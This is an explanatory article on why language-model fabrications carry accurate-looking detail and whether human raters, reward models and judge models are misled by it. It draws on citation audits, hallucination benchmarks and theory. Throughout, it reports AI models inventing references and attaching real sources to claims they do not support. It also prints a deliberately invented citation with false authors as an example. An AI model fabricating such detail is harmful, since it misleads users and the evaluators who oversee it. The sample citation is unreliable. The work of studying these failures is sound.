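# Why fabricated AI output carries convincing detail, and whether evaluators mistake detail for truth

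## What does it mean for an evaluator to be fooled by detail?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write fluent answers to almost any question, some of them false. A fabrication is content that a model presents as fact although it is false and comes from no source. The word implies no intent to deceive. A fabrication often appears alongside names, dates, numbers, places and references, many of which may be accurate. A person or another model usually has to judge whether the answer is right, and can mistake these details for a sign that it is.

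Suppose a user asks a chatbot who wrote the paper on the trade-off between accuracy and informativeness in human estimates. An invented reply:

> Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman wrote "Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty", *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, volume 124, issue 4 (1995), pages 424–432. The paper reports five studies.

The user asked who wrote the paper, so the authorship is the central claim, and it is false. Yaniv and Foster wrote the paper, *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995). The title, journal, volume, issue, year and pages are accurate. "Five studies" is false, since Yaniv and Foster ran three, but it is well-formed, meaning that it has the form and style of a true detail. The accurate details are well-formed too, so a reader who cannot open the paper cannot tell them from the false one.

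### Who evaluates, and what they can see

An evaluator is a person or model that decides whether an answer is correct, or which of two answers is better. Many evaluators are people. Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* that Google contracts thousands of raters through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, and that OpenAI has "AI trainers" who rate chats. According to the article's headline, the trainers cheated with AI, so some labels that look human may come from a model.

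Records of which answers raters preferred make up preference data. Developers use these data to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a score, and they then train other models to write answers that score highly. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the usual rule that connects scores with choices. If two answers score $s_1$ and $s_2$, the probability that the first one wins is

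$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance of winning. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. A judge model does similar work without this special training. It is a language model prompted to grade or compare answers.

Few of these evaluators can look things up. One Google rater interviewed by The Guardian had to complete dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each, according to a passage quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a report that Google had told contractors to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise. A standard reward model has no search step. Judge models often work without a reference answer, as in the experiments in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough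 to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). An evaluator in any of these positions has to rely on features of the answer itself.

### When detail is evidence

Relying on such features can be perfectly sensible. A feature carries information about truth, and so counts as a diagnostic cue, if it turns up more often in true statements than in false ones, or the reverse. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Write $T$ for "the statement is true", $F$ for "it is false" and $D$ for "it is detailed":

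$$\frac{P(T \mid D)}{P(F \mid D)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(D \mid T)}{P(D \mid F)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the odds are even at first, and 80% of true statements and 40% of false ones are detailed. The ratio is 2, so detail raises the odds to two to one and belief from 50% to 67%. If the figures are instead 95% and 93%, the ratio is 1.02 and belief rises to about 50.5%. A casual observer would notice that almost every true statement is detailed in this second case, but detail is very weak evidence of truth because almost every false statement is detailed too. (A *lack* of detail would be slightly stronger evidence, lowering belief to 42%.) If false statements were detailed more often than true ones, detail would be evidence against an answer.

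An evaluator is fooled by detail when the detail raises its belief in a statement by more than the likelihood ratio warrants. An evaluator that accepts a detailed falsehood has not necessarily been fooled. In the 80/40 case, one detailed statement in three is false, so an evaluator can reasonably accept a statement that turns out to be false. The likelihood ratio also depends on the source, so figures from research on human lie detection will be wrong for a machine that puts dates on everything.

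$D$ must also be something the evaluator can observe. "The answer contains a page range" and "the answer contains a page range that I looked up and found correct" are different observations with different ratios, and an evaluator that can't look up sources can make only the first. The evaluator also can't multiply the ratio once per detail. Five independent details with a ratio of 2 each would raise a 50% probability to 97%, but the journal, volume, issue, year and pages in the invented reply all belong to one bibliographic record. A model that has learned the record can reproduce all five and still attach the wrong authors.

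Detail also makes a claim harder to get right. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) treats a claim as a commitment to a set of possible worlds, and a more specific claim commits the speaker to a smaller set. "14 March 1962" can never be more probable than "the early 1960s", because the second is true in every world where the first is. Specificity can still be a sign of accuracy if speakers are specific only when they know the answer. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) found that these two effects nearly cancelled out. They gave 44 students 42 general-knowledge questions and let them choose how finely to answer, for instance by century, decade or exact year. If the students had put every best guess on the finest scale, about 5% would have been right. They used that scale selectively, and 56% of their answers on it were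 right, compared with 51% on the second-coarsest scale and 37% to 55% on the scales between. A listener would have gained very little by trusting the finer answers more.

### Accepting more, or telling apart less well

An evaluator who accepts more false answers when they contain detail may have become worse at telling true from false, or more willing to accept answers whether or not they are true. Signal detection theory separates these two changes. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, start from four outcomes: accepting something true is a hit, accepting something false is a false alarm, rejecting something true is a miss, and rejecting something false is a correct rejection. Someone who cannot tell true from false has many false alarms and many misses, while someone who believes nearly everything has many false alarms but few misses.

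The theory assumes that each answer gives the evaluator some amount of evidence, and that the evaluator accepts whenever this amount exceeds a threshold. Evidence from correct answers follows one bell curve and evidence from wrong answers follows another, with the same spread. Discriminability, $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the curves in units of that spread. The decision criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With $H$ for the hit rate and $FA$ for the false-alarm rate, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard estimates:

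$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(FA)\bigr)$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A lower $c$ means the evaluator accepts output more readily.

If an evaluator accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones without added detail, then $d' = 0.84 - (-0.25) = 1.09$ and $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.84 - 0.25) = -0.29$. The other two rows of the table show what might happen when every answer gains some detail.

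| Case | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Detail lowers the criterion | 90% | 57% | 1.11 | −0.73 |
| Detail lowers discriminability | 71% | 52% | 0.50 | −0.30 |

Evaluators accept more wrong answers in both of the lower rows, so a study that showed them only wrong answers could not determine which row applied. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the shift in the second row lowers accuracy by only 3.5 points (70% to 66.5%), while the share of wrong answers caught drops from 60% to 43%. In the extreme case, as Cai and colleagues point out, a judge that accepts everything scores 50%, the same as one that guesses.

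Both patterns occur in research on news. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (2022), participants who had to hurry became worse at separating true headlines from false ones, but were no more or less inclined overall to call headlines true. This is a concern for anyone who gives raters tight time limits. *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025) recounts a re-analysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham of results from the Bad News game, which aims to teach players to recognise misinformation. In all but two cases, players became more inclined to call headlines false without getting better at picking out the false ones.

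The two problems need different remedies. Telling an evaluator to be stricter can undo a drop in the criterion, though the evaluator will also reject more correct answers. It won't help an evaluator who can no longer tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

An evaluator should lower the criterion for detailed answers if detail is more common in true answers than in false ones, and the likelihood ratio determines by how much. When both kinds of error are equally serious and detail is independent of the evaluator's other evidence, the ideal shift in $c$ is minus the natural logarithm of the ratio, divided by $d'$. For the evaluator in the table, that is −0.63 if the ratio is 2 and −0.02 if it is 1.02. The actual downward shift was a little over 0.4, which is too small in the first case and about twenty times too large in the second. Experimenters who add the same sort of detail to correct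 and wrong answers create a ratio of 1, so any shift they observe is an error within the experiment. Whether it is an error elsewhere depends on how strongly detail is associated with truth there.

### Specificity, length and confidence

"Detail" covers several properties that an answer can have separately. Specificity is how precise a claim is, and confidence is how certain it sounds. "Possibly on 14 March 1962" is more specific than "undoubtedly in the early 1960s" but less confident. Jiang and colleagues build on this difference, since an uncertain model can either hedge a precise claim or make a less precise one. Length is separate from both, because a writer can fill a page without committing to any claim.

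These properties often vary together in studies. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compares replies that have one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic with replies that have two or more of each. It varies confidence separately, by adding hedges or phrases such as "undoubtedly", so its design isolates tone. But the high-detail replies contain both more material and more exact material, and a reader might respond to either. In the fact-checking task, the AI's answer was always correct, so the study has no false-alarm rate, which is needed to compute $d'$ and $c$.

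Bharadwaj and colleagues came closer to separating the properties by rewriting answers to change one feature while keeping the others, including length, about the same. Their vague versions replace a few specific claims with many general ones. Reward models and judge models both chose the vague versions more often than people did, so a preference for broad coverage can lead a model to choose the less specific answer.

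One small experiment suggests that length alone has no simple effect on whether people catch errors. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 people judged 15 model-written solutions to reasoning problems. Seven of the solutions ended in a false conclusion after reasoning that the experimenters had left intact, much as the invented reply puts a false name among true details. The estimated chance of judging these seven correctly was 25% for short solutions, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. Because only seven faulty solutions were spread over three lengths, the higher figure for medium ones may reflect the particular solutions more than their length.

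### Liking, believing and not checking

People can prefer a specific answer without believing it. Yaniv and Foster describe an experiment from their earlier paper in which people compared two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". The experimenters told them the correct figure was 159, which only the wide estimate contained, but 90% still judged the narrow one better. They knew it was wrong and preferred a near miss to a range too wide to be useful. Preference data would record their choice in the same way as a choice by someone who believed the narrow estimate was correct. Yaniv and Foster also note that a listener can reward an informative estimate on hearing it, but can reward accuracy only once the facts are known.

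When detail does lead to a false belief, it can do so in two ways. The evaluator may weigh the detail and count it in the answer's favour, or may never examine it. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to find out whether the evaluator could have spotted the problem. Pradhan and Goley (2026) did this with six language models in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. They wrote workplace message threads in which four sources disagreed about a quantity, such as a customer retention rate, and asked the models for a single estimate. In some threads, the lone dissenter reported a 95% confidence interval (a range meant to allow for sampling error) 0.06 percentage points wide, which is impossibly narrow for a sample of 2,400.

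When the models reviewed that claim by itself, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. When the claim appeared in the thread, the five models whose written reasoning Pradhan and Goley could read questioned the interval in only 12% to 29% of cases. Most of the failures therefore happened because the models didn't check the interval. Persuasion also played a part, because models that did question the interval still endorsed the source in roughly half to three quarters of those cases. Across all three subject areas, impossible statistics increased the dissenter's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did.

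Asking the models to check did not cleanly fix this. Pradhan and Goley tried a checklist that named the exact statistical tests to run, and they describe the outcome of their prompts as blanket scepticism. That slightly overstates the result for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, whose reliance on bad evidence fell more than its reliance on good evidence. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the dissenter, the checklist cut the model's reliance on impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.28, and on valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50.

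An evaluator who rejects a great deal will reject some errors by accident, so general suspicion can also look like skill. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that oversee other models' recommendations, therefore records whether a rejection names the actual fault, which it calls a "right-reason hit". An evaluator who rejected the invented reply because five studies seemed too many for a nine-page paper would have reached the right verdict, but it would not count as a right-reason hit because the evaluator missed the false authors.

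## What do fabricated answers look like when their parts are checked?

The invented reply about human estimates contained six accurate bibliographic details and the names of two people who had not written the paper. Several research teams have checked real fabrications part by part in the same way. Most of them worked on references, because a checker can compare each field (authors, title, venue, year, pages, identifier) with a public record. Prose takes longer to check because the checker has to find the source and read it.

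### A hundred false citations at one conference

GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, ran a citation checker on 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that the AI conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. The software flagged references it could not find on the web or in scholarly databases, and staff then examined those references. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues reported 100 hallucinated references in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. The references came from 53 papers, one of which contained 13 of them.

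Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted these references by their main fault, judging 66 to be wholly invented and 27 to mix real and false fields. Four had a real identifier that leads to a different paper, two contained unfilled template text, and one attached a plausible but non-existent title to what is probably a real researcher's name.

One of the wholly invented references lists four authors and the title "EST: Event spatio-temporal transformer for object recognition with event cameras", on pages 1–5 of the proceedings of ICASSP 2023. The conference is real and the title uses the vocabulary of its field, but the proceedings contain no such paper. The detail "published at ICASSP 2023" names a real conference but is still inaccurate, because nobody wrote the paper.

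The mixtures contain accurate detail. One credits nine power-engineering researchers with "A benchmark model for power system stability controls", in a 2020 issue of a leading journal. The nine did publish a paper together in 2020, but its title, volume, issue and page numbers were different. Someone who knew the group's work could recognise every name and the year and still be wrong about the reference. Another mixture gives the title of a real paper on multistep reasoning, but leaves out two of the authors, adds a researcher who was not one of them, and moves the paper from a 2024 conference to a different one in 2023.

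In an example of the third kind, a reference to a non-existent paper on "few-shot learning" gives the preprint number of a real paper with a different title and authors. The link works, so a reader who clicks on it without checking those details would wrongly conclude that the cited paper exists. This is the main fault in only four references, but Ansari recorded it as a secondary fault in 29 more, including some of the "wholly invented" ones. A third of the references would therefore pass a test that checked only whether the link leads to a real paper.

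Ansari also reports that all 100 references combined at least two kinds of fault, and calls this a critical finding. But this result follows from the method, because the coding procedure assigned each reference a primary and a secondary category. The most common secondary category, at 63%, was a title that sounds right for the field, which is true of almost any fluent title.

One reference cites a supposed 2022 paper called "Neuralrgb-d". The same false citation appeared in the first version of a preprint by Beltran and colleagues, who corrected it in later versions. Ansari infers that a model learned the citation from the preprint during training and then reproduced it. That is possible, but the NeurIPS authors could also have copied it themselves, or a model could have invented the same reference twice. If a person or a model copied it, it was not strictly a fabrication, because it came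 from a source. Nobody knows how many of the other 99 had also appeared in earlier papers.

The percentages need some caution because Ansari coded all the references alone, relying partly on GPTZero's notes, and it is often hard to tell a wholly invented reference from a mixture. GPTZero, which supplied the data, also had an interest in the result because it was using the analysis to promote its citation-checking product, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. The search could only find references that do not match a record, so it missed real sources cited for things they do not contain. The sample also leaves out false references that authors or reviewers removed before publication, which may well have been the cruder ones.

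All 53 papers had passed three to five expert reviewers. Ansari argues that the reviewers missed the false references because of their layers of plausible detail, but the two template references count against this. One has "Firstname Lastname" as its author and includes a note that the link is still to be updated. Nobody who read that could have taken it for a finished reference. The simpler explanation is that reviewers seldom read reference lists closely, and Ansari agrees that checking citations is not part of their normal work. There is no record of which references the reviewers looked at, so the study can't show that detail persuaded any of them.

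### How the mixture varies

*Testing Our Foundations*, a paper by Denny, Barbre and colleagues for a February 2027 conference, found a different mixture of false references in research on computing education. The researchers narrowed 113,588 references from papers published since 2021 to 464 candidates, checked those by hand, and found 30 fabrications in 14 papers. Thirteen were wholly invented. The other 17 had the title of a real paper but false information about its authors, venue or year. All 17 listed at least one false author, and seven of them also listed at least one correct author.

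Mixtures therefore made up 57% of this sample, compared with 27% at NeurIPS. Part of the gap probably comes from the search, since Denny and colleagues looked for references with a real title and the wrong authors. They counted only references with verifiably false information, which excluded those that merely left out some authors. All 30 references came from papers published in 2025 and 2026, although the search went back to 2021. That timing supports the view that language models produced them.

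One of the mixtures closely resembles the invented reply. It has the correct title, conference and identifier for "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", a paper about AI code generation. The three people it lists as authors are all prominent in computing education, but none of them wrote the paper. A reader who followed the identifier would find the right paper and would notice the error only by comparing the names.

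Published papers show only the false references that somebody left in. To see what models produce before any human editing, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, gave 144 questions from six academic fields to Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The models had no web search. They wrote a paragraph with references under five sets of instructions, such as a plain request, a request for a broad survey, or a request for papers from a certain span of years. This gave 17,443 references. A program compared each one with the closest records in two scholarly databases and computed a score:

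$$s = 0.60\,t + 0.20\,a + 0.15\,y + 0.05\,v$$

Here $t$ is title similarity, $a$ is the overlap in authors' surnames, $y$ is year agreement and $v$ is venue similarity, all between 0 and 1. References that scored 0.85 or above counted as existing, those below 0.60 as fabricated, and those in between as unresolved. The reference in the invented reply, in which only the authors are wrong, would score 0.80 and count as unresolved.

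Between 36% and 61% of references were unresolved, depending on the model and the instructions. When Zhao and colleagues checked 35 unresolved references by hand, they found 16 fabrications and four real papers, and could not settle the other 15. The highest share of existing references across all models and instructions was 47.5%. These rates come from older models working from memory, so they are weak evidence of how a current chatbot with a search tool would perform.

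The instruction about dates gives the clearest example of detail that is well-formed but inaccurate. It cut the share of GPT-4o's references that the program could match to a record from 23.5% to 1.9%, yet only 0.1% of the references had a year outside the permitted span. Someone who checked only the format and the dates would have found almost no problems.

Zhao and colleagues also read through fabricated and unresolved references and describe four recurring patterns, though they did not count them:

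- A real journal or conference appears with a title that it never published.
- Surnames from the right field appear together in an author list that belongs to no paper.
- An identifier has valid syntax but leads nowhere, or the model leaves it out.
- A title is a close paraphrase of a real one, near enough to seem familiar.

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) also describe smaller changes, using a list of error types based on false references in real manuscripts. A title may have one technical term replaced by a related one. An author list may add or omit a name, or reverse someone's given name and surname. The year may be slightly off, or a related conference may replace the right one. To test citation checkers, they altered real references to make 2,500 false ones: 1,000 with false titles, 1,000 with false authors and 500 with other errors. Because they chose these numbers,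 the proportions don't show how often each error occurs in practice.

Shi and colleagues count a missing author in a reference as a hallucination (the field's usual term for false or unsupported model output), while Denny and colleagues treat it as an ordinary mistake. People left authors out of references long before language models existed. A broader definition of hallucination includes more references that are largely accurate but have one small fault.

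### Real sources that do not support the claim

A reference can be correct in every field and still fail to support the sentence it follows. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions for testing models. A model wrote that SimpleQA covers "diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the correct paper, but that paper says the questions had to have answers that would not change over time. Someone who looked up the reference would find a real paper on the right subject and would have to read it to discover the error.

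Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The models under test had to support their factual statements with citations, and another model played the user, asking two follow-up questions in each conversation. The researchers took 100 conversations from each subject except programming and sampled up to five atomic claims (short statements holding one piece of information) from every answer. A judge model then searched for each cited source, read the text where it could, and decided whether the reference was correct and whether the source fully supported the claim. A claim that failed either test counted as a hallucination.

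The two strongest setups used web search. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an average hallucination rate of 30%, and GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, released that December, had 38%. Without search, their rates were 60% and 54%. These averages combine two units, because in programming Fan and colleagues counted whole answers with at least one non-existent package or function. The models are also about a year old, and Fan and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, so these are not error rates for everyday use today.

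For the questions about research papers, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong. Subtracting that figure from the total leaves the claims whose reference was correct but did not support them.

| Model | Reference wrong | Reference right, claim unsupported | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2, web search | 6% | 46% | 47% |
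| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 39% | 45% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7% | 23% | 70% |

Search removed most of the wrong references for both models. It barely changed the share of GPT-5.2's claims that cited a correct paper that did not support them, but roughly halved that share for Claude Opus 4.5. Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons: the models could not open the PDFs of many papers, and Claude more often cited encyclopaedic pages, which are presumably easier to read and quote correctly.

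An "unsupported" claim may still be true but have the wrong source attached. Claims that the source supported only in part also counted as unsupported. The judge model also makes mistakes. On a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with human checkers on 88% of decisions about support, while the two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%.

Depending on the model, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer also came up again later in the conversation. A user could easily mistake the repetition for confirmation.

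In a separate test of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about things that were either obscure or non-existent. They might ask for the dimensions of a little-known painting by Abir Karmakar, or which gallery represents a painting they had made up. The models gave false answers more often when the item was real but obscure, and declined to answer more often when it was made up. Fan and colleagues think a faint trace of the real item in the training data encourages the models to guess.

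### Tone and storytelling

The wording of an answer could still warn a reader that a detail is unreliable. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested this with five open-weight models and 142 factual questions. They used two versions of each question, one complete and one missing crucial information. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters marked each answer as right or wrong and recorded whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

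Of the wrong answers, 75.3% were classed as unhedged. Most of these were plain statements, and only 2.1% of all wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The unhedged group also includes answers with weak qualifiers such as "likely", so the share with no sign of doubt is somewhat lower. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging.

Correct answers lacked a hedge more often than wrong answers did (88.9% versus 75.3%). If an answer had a 50% chance of being correct, learning that it had no hedge would raise that chance to only 54% (a likelihood ratio of 88.9/75.3, or about 1.18). A hedge is stronger evidence and would lower the chance from 50% to 31%, but about three quarters of the wrong answers didn't have one.

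The problem is clearer with the incomplete questions. A model that names Geronimo's tribe when the question doesn't say which chief it means has to guess. The models asked for the missing information or declined in about a third of cases and answered the rest, getting 52% of those answers wrong. They hedged 27% of these wrong answers, compared with 22% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The models said whom or what they had assumed the question was about, or mentioned that something was missing, in only 27 of 471 answers. The study covers short answers from open-weight models only, so longer answers and commercial models may differ.

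Fabricated text might also be more like a story than accurate text is. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, measured this with a model they had trained on Reddit posts to distinguish stories from other writing. The score is the model's estimate of the probability that a text is a story. They applied the model to replies from three dialogue datasets in which other researchers had labelled the hallucinations.

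In FaithDial, hallucinated replies averaged 0.620 and truthful ones 0.518. In HaluEval, the averages were 0.655 and 0.638. The FaithDial gap is a little over half a standard deviation. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen hallucinated reply would score higher than a randomly chosen truthful one about 65% of the time in FaithDial and about 53% of the time in HaluEval, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

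The larger gap comes from the original FaithDial replies, which were written by people, not a language model. The writers were discussing a topic and had a passage of text to draw on, and a reply counts as a "hallucination" if it goes beyond that passage, even if it is true. Sui and colleagues also put generic and uncooperative replies in the truthful group. Such replies have little content and so little room for a story, which would lower that group's average.

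ChatGPT wrote the false replies in HaluEval, but the dataset's creators had instructed it to write plausible falsehoods. The style of these replies may differ from how ChatGPT wrote when it made a mistake. A third collection, BEGIN, mixes human replies with output from GPT-2 and other early models, and has averages of 0.658 and 0.561. None of this is good evidence about the errors current models make spontaneously, and a reader has no reason to distrust an answer because it reads like a story.

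### How much of the surrounding detail is accurate?

The share of accurate detail depends on which part of the answer is false, so no single percentage covers all these cases. When the reference itself is fabricated, its accurate details are the ones that match a real paper. By that standard, 27% of the NeurIPS references and 57% of those in computing education mixed some accurate fields with false ones. In the rest, almost all the details were well-formed but not accurate, even when they included a real conference name or a working link.

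When a model makes a false or unsupported statement about a source, its reference to that source is usually correct. On HalluHard's research questions, 63% of GPT-5.2's failed claims had a correct reference when the model worked from memory, and 88% did when it could search the web. For Claude Opus 4.5, the shares were 54% and 76%. Web search made both models more reliable overall, but a larger share of their remaining errors had a correct reference. A reader who checked only whether GPT-5.2's references were correct would have caught 37% of its failed claims when the model worked from memory and 12% when it could search.

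## Why do language models surround a false claim with accurate detail?

The invented reply about human estimates mixed false authors with accurate bibliographic details. A model can produce this mixture without any plan to make the reply convincing. Researchers have proposed several compatible causes, and more than one may contribute to a single false answer. The evidence ranges from a mathematical proof about idealised models to experiments that alter the internal activity of real ones.

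### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software picks one, usually from among the most probable, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

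Training adjusts the model until it predicts a huge collection of text well. That collection contains millions of references laid out in the same order, but perhaps only a few dozen that show who wrote one particular paper. The table lists made-up probabilities for each field of the invented reply.

| Field | Most probable choice | Probability | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | Amos Tversky | 40% | No |
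| Second author, after "Amos Tversky and" | Daniel Kahneman | 97% | No |
| Title | Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty | 80% | Yes |
| Journal, after the title | Journal of Experimental Psychology: General | 90% | Yes |
| Volume, issue and year, after the journal | 124, 4, 1995 | 85% | Yes |
| Pages | 424–432 | 75% | Yes |
| Number of studies | Five | 30% | No |

Tversky and Kahneman wrote a famous 1974 article called "Judgment under Uncertainty", so their names often appear near those words. The correct name, Yaniv, might have a probability of 25% here and not be chosen. After "Amos Tversky and", the model is almost certain to write "Daniel Kahneman", perhaps with a probability of 97%, because the two names so often occur together. That is a good prediction of how such text continues, but it isn't evidence of who wrote this paper. The title and journal have few likely alternatives,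 because everyone who cites the paper copies the same words. Reference lists don't give the number of studies, so the model has much less information for predicting that number.

A reader sees none of these probabilities. A name that won with 40% looks the same as one that won with 97%.

People who have forgotten who wrote a paper usually look it up or leave the reference out. They rarely write a reference with the name missing. Training text therefore contains many complete references and few with an acknowledged gap. When a model that imitates this text doesn't have the name, it will fill one in, though it could in principle leave the name out and note the gap.

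Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, caution against blaming fabrication on word-by-word generation. Any probability distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities, and human speakers also produce one word at a time. Generating text in sequence helps explain why one wrong author's name leads to another, but it doesn't explain why the model lacked the right name, since a system that drafted the whole reference at once would lack it too.

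Limited storage is another possible reason. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that a model of finite size has to compress what it learns, and that compression does the most damage to arbitrary facts such as dates, numerical constants and rare attributes. A model can use one rule for the layout of every reference, but it has to store each birthday separately. Their formal result shows only that for any model there is some function too complex for it to reproduce, not that ordinary dates fail to fit. A date within a known century takes about 15 bits, so a million dates of birth would take up roughly two megabytes, not counting the names attached to them. Models with billions of parameters have room for that. More likely, a rare fact appears too seldom in the training text for the model to learn it.

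### Facts that occur only once

Kalai and colleagues work out mathematically how a shortage of examples leads to false output. They begin with the idea that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. A model that can't distinguish a person's real birthday from 364 wrong ones will also write wrong birthdays.

To make this precise, they divide all plausible texts into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$, and suppose that the training text contains no errors. The model's error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability it gives to texts in $E$. They then use the same model as a classifier. Half of the test items are real text and half are errors drawn at random, and the classifier labels an item valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

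$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of real text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

In the proof, if the classifier accepts an error, the model must have given that text a probability above $1/|E|$, which adds to the model's error rate. If the classifier rejects 30% of real text because it falls below that threshold, then 30% of the model's output, give or take $\delta$, falls below it too. Valid texts below the threshold have a probability of at most $1/|E|$ each, or $|V|/|E|$ in total, so nearly all of that output must be false.

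The result depends on $\delta$ being small, and the usual training method tends to make it so. If too much or too little of the model's output lay above the threshold, raising or lowering all those probabilities together would improve its predictions, and training is designed to make such improvements. OpenAI's published tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this. The model was well calibrated after pretraining, the initial training on text, and less so after the later training that turned it into an assistant.

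Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, linked how often a calibrated model should be wrong to the facts that appear exactly once in its training text. They used an estimator devised by Alan Turing: the number of items that occur only once in a sample, divided by the size of the sample, approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays mentioned in a collection of text appear only once, about 20% of further birthday mentions would concern somebody whose birthday the collection lacks. A calibrated model that gives dates as readily as its training text does should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors need not involve the birthdays mentioned once, which the model may have memorised. The number of those birthdays matters because it indicates how many others are missing from the text.

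The version by Kalai and colleagues allows for questions and for "I don't know". With $N$ training examples and a share $\text{sr}$ of facts seen once, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. If $\text{sr}$ is 20% and $N$ is 100 million, the bound is about 18% before subtracting $\delta$. If $N$ is 10,000, the bound is below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

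The proof assumes error-free training text, one way of phrasing each fact, and questions drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect real conditions to produce more errors. The proof also assumes, more doubtfully, that each answer is random and independent of all the others. Kalai and Vempala's earlier proof needed a similar assumption. According to *Innovation* (2026), it required every unseen statement to be about equally likely to be true, or at least within a fixed factor of the average. But real facts can be partly predicted from related ones. A person's field and age make some universities and decades much more probable than others, so a model that has never seen the record can still guess part of it correctly.

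In an example where hints may have helped, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in May 2025, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

| | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual record | Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
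| DeepSeek | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT | 2007 |

All three titles suit a computer scientist who works on machine learning. ChatGPT also got the university right and missed the year by one. None of the models got the title right, which has by far the most possible values and probably appears in the fewest documents. This is only an illustration, since it covers one question and three models.

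The theorem can't explain such mixtures by itself. It counts any response containing a falsehood as an error, so it doesn't distinguish an answer with one wrong year from an answer with nothing right. Applying the argument separately to the university, the year and the title is a natural extension, but Kalai and colleagues don't prove it. The bound also applies only to models that have just been pretrained, while most people use models that have had further training.

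It also doesn't make fabrication unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never fabricate if it answered a fixed list of questions from stored answers and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that every model must hallucinate. In their construction, the correct answer to some question is defined to differ from whatever the model outputs. "I don't know" would also differ from the correct answer, so an honest refusal counts as a hallucination.

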